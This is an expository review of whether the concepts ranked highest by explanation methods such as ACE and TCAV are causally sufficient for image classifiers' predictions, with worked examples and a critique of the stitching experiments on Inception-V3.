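# Whether concept-based explanations of image classifiers are causally sufficient for predictions

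## Concepts, classifiers and what it means for a concept to be enough

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Accurate classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training that nobody can read as rules. A concept-based explanation describes a classifier in familiar terms by listing visual features, such as stripes, wheels or jerseys, and ranking them by how much they seem to matter for a class. A high rank for stripes does not show that stripes alone would be enough to make the network output "zebra". Testing that stronger claim requires a careful definition of "enough".

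### From pixels to a prediction

A colour picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by learned weights, adds them up in many combinations and applies a simple non-linear function. The results, called activations, go to the next layer. In a network trained on photographs, early activations tend to track colours and textures, and late ones track objects more closely. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the top prediction.

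The central experiment on concepts used Inception-V3, a network that assigns images to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such a network always outputs a class, even for a blank grey square, and its top prediction can have very low confidence. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025), ResNet50, another standard network, classifies a photograph of a washbasin correctly with 60% confidence. For a small patch of the same photograph, the top prediction is still "washbasin", but with 4% confidence.

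### Heatmaps and concepts

The older style of explanation is the heatmap, or saliency map. It shows how much the class score would move if each pixel changed slightly, using bright and dark regions over the photograph. Each heatmap covers only one picture. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of heatmaps of two cats, with the ears brighter in one of them. The two maps don't show how much ears matter for "cat" in general, so somebody has to look through many maps and form an impression.

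A concept is a visual feature that recurs across images of a class and that people can recognise. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) concede that a precise definition is hard and list desired properties instead. Each example of a concept should be meaningful on its own, and different viewers should see the same meaning in it. Examples of a concept should also look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts. The concept should also matter for the prediction.

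In practice, a concept is either a set of image segments or a direction in the network's activations. Segments are connected regions that a segmentation algorithm cuts out of images, and the ACE method of Ghorbani and colleagues gathers them automatically. To find the direction for "striped", Kim and colleagues feed the network pictures of striped things and random pictures, train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations at one layer, and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary. An experimenter can paste a segment into a photograph, but a direction exists only inside the network and has to be tested there.

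### Putting a concept in and taking it out

An intervention sets one part of a system to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) define this formally as replacing a variable's equation with a constant. For an image, this means overwriting some pixels, keeping the others, and running the network again.

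Interventions are needed because concepts often occur together in images. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of photographs in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together (correlation 0.8). A classifier trained on these photographs may still ignore cars when it identifies bicycles. In that case, counting co-occurrences would make "car" look relevant to "bicycle", but editing the cars out of the bicycle photographs would leave the output virtually unchanged, showing that the classifier does not rely on them.

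A concept is *necessary* for a prediction if removing it changes the prediction. It is *sufficient* if its presence is enough to produce the prediction, under stated conditions on the rest of the input.

The philosopher and computer scientist Judea Pearl defined sufficiency and necessity as probabilities, and *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definitions. The probability of sufficiency is how often the outcome appears when the cause is added to cases where both were absent. The probability of necessity is how often the outcome disappears when the cause is removed from cases where both were present. For images, a sufficiency test starts from pictures of something else and a necessity test starts from pictures of the class, so the result of one does not give the result of the other. These probabilities are hard to obtain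 in medicine or economics because nobody observes the same patient with and without the aspirin. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives bounds on them from ordinary data. The problem mostly goes away with a classifier, since one can run it on both versions of a picture.

Sufficiency can then be written as

$$\mathrm{Suf}_D(c,t) = \Pr_{u \sim D}\big[\, f(u \text{ with } c \text{ put in}) = t \,\big]$$

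where $c$ is the concept, $t$ is the target class (the class that the concept is supposed to trigger), $f$ gives the top prediction, and $u$ is a context, meaning everything in the input other than the concept, drawn from a stated set $D$. When $D$ is a batch of test images, this is the trigger rate: the share of them for which the top prediction is the target class. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use essentially the same quantity. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) has a close relative that averages the model's output over the contexts and asks whether the average stays within a tolerance of the original output.

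A figure for sufficiency has a definite meaning only relative to a specified set of contexts, the subscript $D$. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with arsonists in a dry forest. In some contexts one dropped match burns the forest down, and in another it takes two. A single match is therefore sufficient relative to the first group of contexts, but not once the other context is added to the set.

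A claim of sufficiency also needs a comparison. If the network already outputs "zebra" for the blank background, then any concept counts as sufficient for zebra on that background. To account for this, Goyal and colleagues subtract the average output with the concept removed from the average output with it inserted.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) measures the sufficiency of stripes for "zebra" by averaging the predictions on images that contain stripes. This resembles a measure of causal sufficiency but differs from it, because photographs with zebra stripes usually also show a zebra's head and legs. Stripes could therefore score highly even if the network ignored them entirely.

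### Three strengths of the claim

The choice of $D$ separates three claims that people make with the same word.

The weakest is that the concept is enough on a blank background, with everything else deleted. Next comes the claim that it is enough in most other photographs, where the rest of the picture shows something unrelated or even favours another class. The strongest is that it is enough whatever the rest of the input is. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, draw matching distinctions under the names deletion sufficiency, probabilistic sufficiency and sufficiency proper. (Logicians call a smallest part that meets the strongest standard a prime implicant.)

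The strongest claim implies the other two, as long as the blank background counts as a possible input. The two weaker claims do not imply each other. For example, a concept might be enough for the prediction in nine photographs out of ten but not on a plain grey background, because that background is only one context, and an unusual one.

A patch that produces a label when the rest of the image is deleted can stop producing it when more of the image is restored. Weinbauer and colleagues give a simple example from text, where "great" signals a positive review but "not great" signals a negative one. Image classifiers behave the same way. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug that ResNet50 labels "ladybug" on a masked background. Restoring a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both ten and twenty) changes the label to "eft", a young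 newt, even though ResNet50 labels the full photograph "ladybug".

The complete image is always trivially sufficient in the strongest sense, as Weinbauer and colleagues point out, because every input to an image classifier has the same size and nothing can vary once every pixel is fixed. Some sufficient part therefore always exists, and the important question is whether a much smaller part is also sufficient. Pasting experiments cannot prove that a concept is sufficient in this strongest sense, because the claim covers every possible surrounding, but one failure refutes it.

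### One image and a whole class

Saying that a striped patch is enough for one photograph to be classified as a zebra is a claim about a single image, while saying that stripes are enough for "zebra" is a claim about a class, averaged over many striped segments and contexts. A trigger rate of 60% might mean that every segment is enough in 60% of contexts, or that 60% of the segments are enough in every context and the rest never are. The second case suggests that the concept as people name it is a mixture, and that the network responds to something narrower.

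Claims about a class can also be confounded. Goyal and colleagues stress that when an explanation summarises hundreds of photographs, anything that tends to accompany a concept can be mistaken for the concept itself. This problem does not arise for a single fixed image, because the pixels determine the output and a concept cannot correlate with anything when nothing varies.

### What an importance score leaves open

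An importance score ranks concepts by how much they appear to matter for a class. The best-known is the TCAV score of Kim and colleagues. They take all images of a class, shift each image's activations slightly along the concept's direction, and report the fraction of images for which the class score goes up. The size of the increase doesn't affect the TCAV score. The images also already contain the other features of the class. When the concept is stripes and the class is zebra, for example, the rest of the zebra is already there. A concept can therefore score 1.0 even if it adds very little to the class score and could never produce the prediction alone.

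The TCAV score can be high even when the concept has no effect on the prediction. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) therefore describes TCAV as a measure of association.

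Feng and colleagues argue that TCAV measures the necessity of a concept. They mean observational necessity, which is how often the concept is present when the network predicts the class, so their claim is consistent with the coloured bars. Green is present in about 90% of the bars that the network labels vertical, although no vertical bar needs it. Ghorbani and colleagues move from necessity to sufficiency. They define an important concept as one whose presence is necessary for correct prediction, rank concepts by TCAV, and then conclude from a test on blank backgrounds that their concepts are important enough to be sufficient. The test may well support that conclusion, but the importance scores do not.

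Evidence from outside vision is similar. Mothilal and Tan tested the features that two standard scoring methods, LIME and SHAP, ranked highest in datasets on income and credit. In two of their three datasets, a top-ranked feature's measured sufficiency was near zero, meaning that holding it fixed did almost nothing to keep the prediction from changing. This is a strict test because their procedure searches for changes that flip the prediction instead of drawing contexts at random.

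### A worked example

Suppose a crude classifier outputs "fire engine" whenever a photograph scores at least 10 points. Red paint adds 6 points, a ladder adds 10 and wheels add 4. In a set of 100 photographs of fire engines, all show red paint and wheels, and 50 also show a ladder. In a set of 100 street photographs, none show red paint or a ladder, and 40 show wheels.

| Concept | Evidence | Fire engines missed after removal | Enough on a blank background? | Street photographs triggered | Sign-based importance |
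|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red paint | 6 | 50 of 100 | No | 40 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Ladder | 10 | 0 of 50 | Yes | 100 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Wheels | 4 | 50 of 100 | No | 0 of 100 | 1.0 |

Red paint is influential but not enough. Removing it makes half the correct predictions wrong, but alone it reaches only 6. The ladder is enough but never needed, because every photograph with a ladder also has red paint and wheels, which already add up to 10. Ranking concepts by how many correct predictions are lost when each is removed would therefore put the ladder, the only sufficient concept, last. TCAV, which counts signs, gives all three concepts the maximum score of 1.0, since more of any of them always raises the total. Ranking by the size of each contribution would put the ladder first but still wouldn't show whether it is enough, because raising the threshold to 11 would make it insufficient without changing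 any weight.

The results in the street column depend on which photographs are used. In 100 photographs of a car park, all showing wheels, red paint would trigger the classifier every time. Now suppose a brick wall counts as −3 and appears in 20 of the street photographs without wheels. The ladder still works on a blank background, but it now works in only 80 of the 100 street photographs, so it is no longer guaranteed to work whatever else the picture contains.

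Real networks differ from this sum in two important ways. First, the threshold varies between images, because the target class has to outscore 999 others and the rest of the photograph provides evidence for some of them. Second, the sum doesn't depend on where the ladder is, but a network's output might.

The question is whether the concepts that explanation methods rank highest for a class are sufficient for the network to predict that class, and at which of the three strengths. Where they are, we also need to know whether texture, local shape or the arrangement of parts produces the prediction, and how much we can infer from a network's output on a cut-and-pasted picture about how it handles photographs.

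## How concepts are found, ranked and checked in photographs

To test whether a classifier's top-ranked concepts are sufficient for its predictions, researchers must first find and rank the concepts. ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations) does both without human labels. It takes a trained network and photographs of one class, and returns a ranked list of concepts. The method first appeared as DTCAV in a draft by Ghorbani, Wexler and Kim (2019), *Automating interpretability*. The experiments in both the draft and the published paper use Inception-V3 and 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

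### Cutting photographs into concepts

ACE works on one class at a time, starting from 50 training images of that class. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, asked why 50 was enough. The reply was that the importance score already works with 10 to 20 examples of a concept, and that the concepts of a class are probably present in many of its pictures.

The SLIC algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, dividing each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The largest segments tend to contain objects and large parts, and the smaller ones contain patches of colour and texture. One photograph gives up to 145 segments, and the class up to 7,250. Many cover nearly the same area, so the program removes near-duplicates using Jaccard similarity (the area two segments share, divided by the area they cover together).

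Each remaining segment then goes through the network alone. The program enlarges it to the full input size and fills the space around its irregular outline with a uniform grey (pixel value 117). A wheel that took up a small corner of the photograph now fills the frame, possibly stretched. ACE's developers agreed with a reviewer that this rescaling could add noise, but cited Dabkowski and Gal (2017), *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, as finding that ImageNet classifiers are fairly robust to changes in aspect ratio. This overstates the source, which resizes image crops without regard to aspect ratio and remarks only that this "seems to work well in practice". ACE's developers added that their own experiments showed the same robustness.

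ACE uses each segment's activations at mixed_8, a late layer of Inception-V3, as its coordinates, so segments with similar activations lie close together. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the segments into 25 groups. It places 25 centres and moves them until each segment belongs to the nearest centre and each centre is the average of its group. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and discards the rest.

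A cluster also has to be common enough in the class. In the draft it survives if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the 50 images. The ball in "basketball" is an example, since there is usually one in every picture.
- Its segments come from a quarter to a half of the images, and there are more than 40 of them. Hands in basketball pictures pass this way.
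- Its segments come from more than a tenth of the images, and there are more than 80 of them. A crowd of spectators is rare, but where it appears it covers a large area and breaks into many segments.

(The size thresholds must apply before the trimming, because no cluster has more than 40 segments afterwards.)

At most 1,000 segments remain, the most typical ones in the network's representation. A human face that appeared in one zebra photograph has been removed. But no step so far has used the class score. Grass behind a water bird passes the filters as easily as the bird's beak, because both recur in the photographs. The ranking alone has to distinguish the features the network uses from those that are merely common in the photographs.

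The settings in the code that Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) released as *ACE* are worth checking before repeating the procedure. The example command runs a different network, GoogleNet, at layer mixed4c, and the release includes weights only for that network.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

To check whether the clusters make sense to people, Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 participants sets of six pictures and asked them to find the one that did not belong. After four practice questions, participants answered 15 questions that used ACE concepts and 15 that used concepts people had labelled by hand. They were right on 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the hand-labelled ones.

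Participants also described sets of segments in one word. According to the authors' reply to NeurIPS, an average of 56% of participants chose the same word for a set and 77% chose one of its two most frequent words, while any two participants agreed on an average of 5.8 of the 15 sets. The authors take this as strong evidence that each set captures one coherent concept. That is probably true, but their example of the answers ("bike, wheel, motorbike") mixes a part with the whole. The difference matters for a test of sufficiency because it would be more surprising if a wheel were enough for the network to output a vehicle class than if a whole motorbike were.

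The ACE paper lists several drawbacks of the method. ACE finds only concepts that a group of pixels can show, so it may miss complex or abstract ones. It segments images at the same three resolutions for every class, although some classes would do better with others. For the European gallinule, a water bird, a segment containing the entire bird would have helped. Some concepts look like duplicates. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and its authors don't know whether the network represents them differently. A few clusters look incoherent to people, though none of these ranked among the top five concepts of its class.

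Duplicate concepts can each look unnecessary in a causal test even when the network depends on what they represent. If concepts for three kinds of ocean provide the same evidence, removing one leaves the other two, and the network may not change its prediction.

One reviewer of Ghorbani and colleagues called their list of desired properties for concepts "ill-defined, inconsistent, and overall vacuous", and could not tell from it whether a zebra pattern was a high-level concept or just a texture. The reviewer also warned that segmentation can produce garbage, which would make the concepts useless for debugging a network. The human checks reduce the concern about segmentation, but the definition is still a problem because an explanation that lists "zebra pattern" doesn't show whether the network responds to the striped texture or to the shape of the body part in the segment.

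*Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) credits ACE with finding understandable concepts, but argues that methods of this kind often trade off faithful measurement of importance against understandability.

### The TCAV score

ACE ranks its concepts with TCAV, a method from Kim and colleagues. ACE uses the enlarged segments of one cluster to determine a concept's direction in the activations (its concept vector).

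Write $a(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at the chosen layer, $h_k$ for the function that the remaining layers compute from those activations to the logit of class $k$, and $v_c$ for the concept vector, scaled to length one. The directional derivative is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move along $v_c$:

$$S_{c,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v_c) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_c$$

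The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the logit rises with each single activation. Multiplying it by $v_c$, entry by entry, and adding up gives the rate for a step in the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of class images for which this rate is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{c,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is a set of images of the class. ACE uses new images here, different from the 50 that supplied the segments.

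Suppose a layer has only two activations, the concept vector for stripes is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and there are four zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Directional derivative | Counts towards the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | Yes |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | Yes |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | Yes |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | No |

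The TCAV score is 3/4, or 0.75, and the average derivative is 0.375. Dividing the gradients of the first three photographs by 100 shrinks their derivatives to 0.004, 0.006 and 0.007. The TCAV score is still 0.75, but the average derivative over all four photographs falls to about −0.05, so a small step towards stripes now lowers the zebra logit on average.

Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that includes the size of the derivatives. *LG-CAV* (2024) describes the score as incomplete because it checks only whether the angle between the concept vector and the gradient is acute. Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, offers one score that counts signs and another that uses magnitudes, both documented in its *Concept-based Interpretability*.

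TCAV would not measure sufficiency even if it included the magnitudes of the derivatives. Each derivative describes an infinitely small step, and a network is far from linear over the distance between a picture with no stripes and one with many. The derivative also covers only the logit of the class being explained. If a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit by one unit and another class's logit by two, the derivative for zebra is positive even though zebra has become less likely relative to the other class.

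A concept's score is the share of photographs in which a small step towards that concept raises the class score. For the European gallinule, Ghorbani and colleagues found a score of 0.73 for the grass in the background and 0.46 for parts of the bird, which is close to the neutral value of 0.5. They conclude that the network treats the background as much more important. However, the network might still need the bird, and grass alone might never be enough for it to output "European gallinule". The same caution applies to their best-known example, in which basketball players' jerseys scored higher than the ball.

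### How stable the ranking is

A concept vector depends on which random pictures the analyst compares the concept with, and even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. On GoogleNet, this removed a spurious result in which dots scored highly for zebras. ACE compares each concept's scores with those of "concepts" made from random images, with more than 20 random sets recommended in its code. A concept that passes such a test has a consistent direction of influence, but that influence may be minute.

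Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same concept may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, which would change the conclusion from a positive influence to none. They prove that the variance of the concept vector falls roughly as one over the number of random pictures. The score doesn't necessarily settle down with it, because an image whose derivative is almost exactly zero can flip its vote after the slightest change in the vector. More random pictures do not cure this. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose to replace the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one,

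$$\overline{\mathrm{TCAV}}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Phi(\alpha\, S_{c,k}(x))\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply. An image with a derivative near zero then contributes about one half. This mostly helps with borderline concepts. The concepts that matter for sufficiency tests sit at the top of the ranking, where the derivatives are usually positive in nearly every image, although a class with many concepts near 1.0 can have a rather arbitrary top five.

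TCAV scores also depend on how the analyst trains the concept vectors. In *LG-CAV*, a different method of training them raises the average TCAV score of concepts for closely related classes in ResNet-50 from 84% to 98%. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the 14-point difference comes from how the vectors were trained.

Position is a more specific problem for ACE. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that concept vectors can depend on where in the image the concept appears, as well as being inconsistent across layers and entangled with the vectors of other concepts. They can depend on position because Kim and colleagues flatten a layer's activations into one list, in which each location in the image has its own entries. ACE learns its vectors from segments that fill the frame, then applies them to photographs in which the same feature may be small and off to one side. It is hard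 to say how much this distorts the ACE rankings without measuring it, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences between scores.

TCAV passed one check against an intervention. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then ran the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score of the image content stayed high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose together as the captions became less reliable. The score evidently reflects which of the two, caption or image content, a network relies on. But removing the caption leaves the whole cab in the picture, so TCAV might pass this test and still fail to identify the one part of the cab that would be enough for the prediction.

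### Smallest sufficient and smallest destroying concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the ranking on photographs using two ideas that Dabkowski and Gal had defined for a single image. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

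The sufficient region and the destroying region can differ a lot in size. In a photograph of seals, a search over possible masks found a very small sufficient region containing parts of one seal's face and its whiskers. The classifier labelled this fragment a seal with more than 90% confidence, although Dabkowski and Gal think that even a person would struggle to recognise it. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover all the evidence for seals in the picture. Any one face may be enough for the prediction, so removing only one has little effect.

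ACE applies the same idea to concepts. The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the network to predict the class, and the smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. The test used 1,000 validation images from the 100 classes. The program cut each image into segments and assigned each segment to the concept whose cluster was nearest in activation space. It then added the segments to an empty image, or deleted them from the full one, one concept at a time in order of TCAV score, and recorded the network's accuracy after each step.

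Ghorbani and colleagues report that adding the top five concepts brings accuracy to within 80% of the original, which presumably means four fifths of it. Removing the top five makes the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. The draft had 90% for adding and about 70% for removing, so the figures probably depend on details of the set-up, but the qualitative result is the same in both versions. Adding or removing the lowest-ranked concepts first has far less effect, and a random order falls in between.

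This is good evidence that the ranking contains information about what the network uses, but it doesn't show that the sets are the smallest possible. Dabkowski and Gal search for a small region, whereas ACE adds concepts in a fixed order and stops when accuracy is high. In the crude fire-engine classifier, all three concepts tie on TCAV score, so the order could be paint, wheels, ladder. The curve would then reach full accuracy after two concepts, without showing that the ladder alone is enough. Five is therefore an upper limit on how many concepts the network needs for that level of accuracy.

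### Necessary in the definition, sufficient in the conclusion

The published paper starts with necessity and ends with sufficiency, but in the draft the authors asked from the start whether they could discover concepts that are coherent to people "while sufficient for prediction". The paper's removal curve gives evidence about necessity, and its addition curve gives evidence about sufficiency.

Both curves also show the effects of groups of concepts rather than individual ones. Removing red paint, wheels and ladder together makes the crude classifier miss every fire engine, although the ladder is never necessary. A failure rate above 80% after removing five concepts shows that the network needed at least one of the five, but not that it needed each of them. Similarly, a success after adding five concepts does not show whether any one of them would be enough alone, which is how people usually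 understand the claim that jerseys are enough for "basketball".

The more serious problem is that the added segments stay where they were in the photograph. Five concepts of a police van might be the lettering, a wheel, a window, some bodywork and a light. With all five in place, the picture shows a recognisable van, with the wheels under the body, the light on top and most of the outline. Accuracy would go up whether the network responded to the five features or to their layout.

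Removal has the same ambiguity. Cutting the wheels out of a van destroys the wheels, but it also breaks up the outline of the van and leaves wheel-shaped holes. (Dabkowski and Gal warn that every way of deleting evidence adds some new evidence, which is a separate difficulty.)

The comparison orders do not settle the question either, because they match only the number of concepts, and five high-ranked concepts may cover much more of the object than five low-ranked ones. Suppose the top five are mostly parts of the animal and the bottom five are mostly sky and grass. Adding the top five restores the animal's shape, while adding the bottom five restores the landscape, so the gap between the curves would appear even in a network that ignored the individual parts and used only the overall shape. A fair control would add the same area of the same object in the same places, with the features inside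 it scrambled.

ACE cannot identify layout as a separate concept, because each concept is a set of connected regions and the relation between two separate regions is not a region. ACE therefore attributes to the parts whatever their arrangement contributes to the prediction. Keeping the segments but discarding their positions would remove that contribution, but when Ghorbani and colleagues did this, the network almost never recognised a police van.

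## Stitching important concepts onto a blank image

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether a class's important concepts are enough for the prediction without the object's structure. They asked, for example, whether Inception-V3 would output "zebra" for black and white stripes alone, with no head, legs or body. The experiment is better known for its successes, but it failed for the police van.

For each of their 100 classes, they took the four concepts with the highest TCAV scores and placed randomly chosen segments of them at random positions on a blank image. They made 100 of these images per class, ran all 10,000 through the network and counted how often the top prediction was the target class. This trigger rate measures the weakest of the three kinds of sufficiency, because everything except the segments is blank.

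The trigger rate was above 80% for 20 classes, including zebra and liner (a large passenger ship), and above 40% for more than half of the classes. The paper also shows stitched images of basketball jerseys, king snakes and lionfish that the network classified correctly. It bases its conclusion about sufficiency on these figures and notes that the result fits other findings on the network's bias toward texture.

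The earlier draft describes a slightly different version of the experiment and reports more about it.

| | Draft | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts per class | The number that worked best for that class | Four |
| Classes above 80% | Zebra, leopard and drilling platform named | 20, with zebra and liner named |
| Classes above 40% | About half | More than half |
| Average over all classes | 39.6% | Not reported |
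| Low-ranked concepts, stitched the same way | About 1% | Not reported |
| Failures named | Police van, jinrikisha (rickshaw), bullet train | None |

### How large the effect is

Both versions give the rate expected by chance as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes, a uniform random guess is right once in 1,000 tries, or 0.1%. The error probably came from adding a percent sign to the fraction 0.001. A trigger rate of 80% is therefore 800 times chance, not 80,000 times. The result still holds, because uniform guessing would get about 10 of the 10,000 stitched images right, while the published figures imply at least 2,891 (20 classes with at least 81 successes each, and 31 more with at least 41 each).

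Uniform chance is a poor baseline because a network's predictions on strange images aren't spread evenly across labels. It may predict a few labels much more often than others for anything that looks like a collage. The 1% that the draft reports for low-ranked concepts is a more realistic baseline, and is ten times uniform chance.

With 100 images per class, the rate for any one class is approximate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is 71% to 87% for 80 successes in 100 and 31% to 50% for 40 successes. If the experiment were repeated, some classes just above a threshold would probably fall below it, and some just below would rise above it.

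These intervals are too narrow because the 100 images are not quite independent. ACE keeps at most 40 segments per concept, so the same segments appear in many images. If a single concept decides the outcome for some class, the 100 images contain at most 40 different examples of it, and 32 successes in 40 give an interval of 65% to 90%.

According to the draft, the 100 classes were chosen at random, so we can cautiously extrapolate to the rest of ImageNet. If 20 of 100 random classes exceed 80%, the share among all 1,000 classes is likely between 13% and 29%.

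Neither version gives separate trigger rates for the jerseys, king snakes or lionfish. The pictures show that Inception-V3 can output "basketball" for a few scattered jerseys, but not how often it does.

### The classes that did worse

In the published figures, up to 49 classes score at or below 40%, and 80 classes score at or below 80%. The paper neither lists these classes nor shows any of their stitched images, and the examples in its appendix are all successes. If "sufficient" means that the segments produce the correct prediction at least four times in five, the conclusion holds for about a fifth of the classes.

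The draft calls a class "stitchable" if its trigger rate is above 40%, and reports that the stitchable classes, about half of the 100, averaged more than 70%. Half the classes at 70% account for 35 points of the overall 39.6% average. That leaves at most 4.6 points for the other half, so those classes averaged at most about 9%. (This figure would be 15% with 45 stitchable classes and 2% with 55.) The overall average therefore describes hardly any class well. There seems to be one group of classes for which scattered segments usually work and another for which they rarely do.

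The draft concludes that the general structure of the image is also necessary for police vans, jinrikishas and bullet trains, where the rate was close to zero. That is plausible, but the failures alone don't establish it.

The network may misclassify a stitched image because the segments also fit a similar class. Wheels, windows and white bodywork are evidence for a police van, but also for an ambulance or a minibus. If the network outputs "ambulance", the experiment counts a failure even though the segments were enough for the network to detect roughly the right kind of vehicle.

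Poor concepts are another possible cause. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, ran ACE on 50 images of ambulances and found that the top concepts fell mostly on the background. The concepts covered the vehicle only after they used a heatmap to mask out the surroundings. Scattering pieces of road and sky on a blank image would be a poor test of whether the parts of an ambulance are enough for the prediction.

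To show that the prediction failed for lack of structure, one would have to put the same segments back in their proper places and see the prediction return. The addition test on photographs comes close, because it keeps the top five concepts in place, and they restored most of the network's accuracy. But unlike stitching, it restores every segment of those concepts that the photograph contains, which may be most of the object, and it uses validation photographs instead of training ones. Arrangement probably accounts for a large part of the gap between the two results, but these figures don't show how large.

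### Structure inside a segment

Placing the segments at random destroys their arrangement but leaves the inside of each segment intact. This biases the result towards the conclusion that the network does not need structure, because a large enough segment could contain the whole object.

The segments probably include few whole objects. At its coarsest, ACE cuts a photograph into 15 segments, which cover about 7% of the picture each on average. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the object in an average class fills 35.8% of the image, and even in the 537 classes with the smallest objects the average is 24.1%. A typical coarse segment is therefore less than a fifth the size of a typical object. Most segments are smaller still, since 130 of the 145 per photograph come from finer cuts. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) measured ACE's segments in four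 other networks and found average sizes between 1.0% and 2.8% of the image, depending on the network and the layer.

However, averages don't rule out exceptions. SLIC follows colour boundaries, so it can cleanly separate a distant white ship from a blue sea. If some of the liner segments contain a complete ship, the high trigger rate for liners shows only that Inception-V3 recognises small ships on blank backgrounds. The liner result is therefore hard to interpret without looking at the segments. A patch of zebra skin contains no anatomy, however large it is, so the zebra result is good evidence that the network can recognise a zebra without the animal's overall shape. Repeating the experiment with only the finest segments, which each cover about 1.25% of the image, would mostly settle whether the liner result depends on complete ships.

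### Segments selected with the network's help

ACE takes its segments from the images Inception-V3 was trained on. The network may respond more strongly to these segments than to equally good segments of new photographs, which would raise the trigger rate. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the addition test worked on validation photographs, but the published rates strictly apply only to segments of training images. This is easy to fix by stitching segments of new photographs instead, since ACE can already assign them to its existing concepts.

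The clustering also makes a high trigger rate more likely, because ACE sorts and trims the segments by the activations of the network under test. A jersey that the network represents unusually is left out of the "jersey" concept. A set of jerseys collected by eye would include such cases and would probably have a lower trigger rate. The experiment therefore supports a claim about features that Inception-V3 groups together and people recognise as jerseys, not about jerseys in general. Running the same stitched images through a network that wasn't used to select them would show how much the selection matters.

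The ranking may bias the result in the opposite direction. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) points out that ACE trains its concept vectors by comparing resized patches with complete random images. The vector may partly capture the resizing instead of the concept, especially in networks that are sensitive to scale. If this puts the wrong concepts in the top four, the stitched images leave out better ones, and the trigger rate is lower than it could have been. The problem can't be overwhelming, because the high-ranked concepts did much better than the low-ranked ones in the draft.

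### Four concepts at once

Each stitched image contains segments of four concepts, so the experiment, like the addition test, does not test any concept on its own. In the crude fire-engine classifier, red paint and wheels would have a trigger rate of 100% together and 0% separately.

Even if single concepts do sometimes work alone, the rate for four of them exaggerates what each can do. Suppose each of the four has the same probability $q$ of triggering the class, independently of the others, and one success is enough. The rate for the stitched image is then

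$$r = 1 - (1 - q)^4$$

A rate of 80% requires a $q$ of only 33%, and a rate of 40% requires 12%. At the other extreme, one concept might produce the entire 80% rate while the other three contribute nothing. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases. A concept might also do better alone if one of the others is evidence for a different class.

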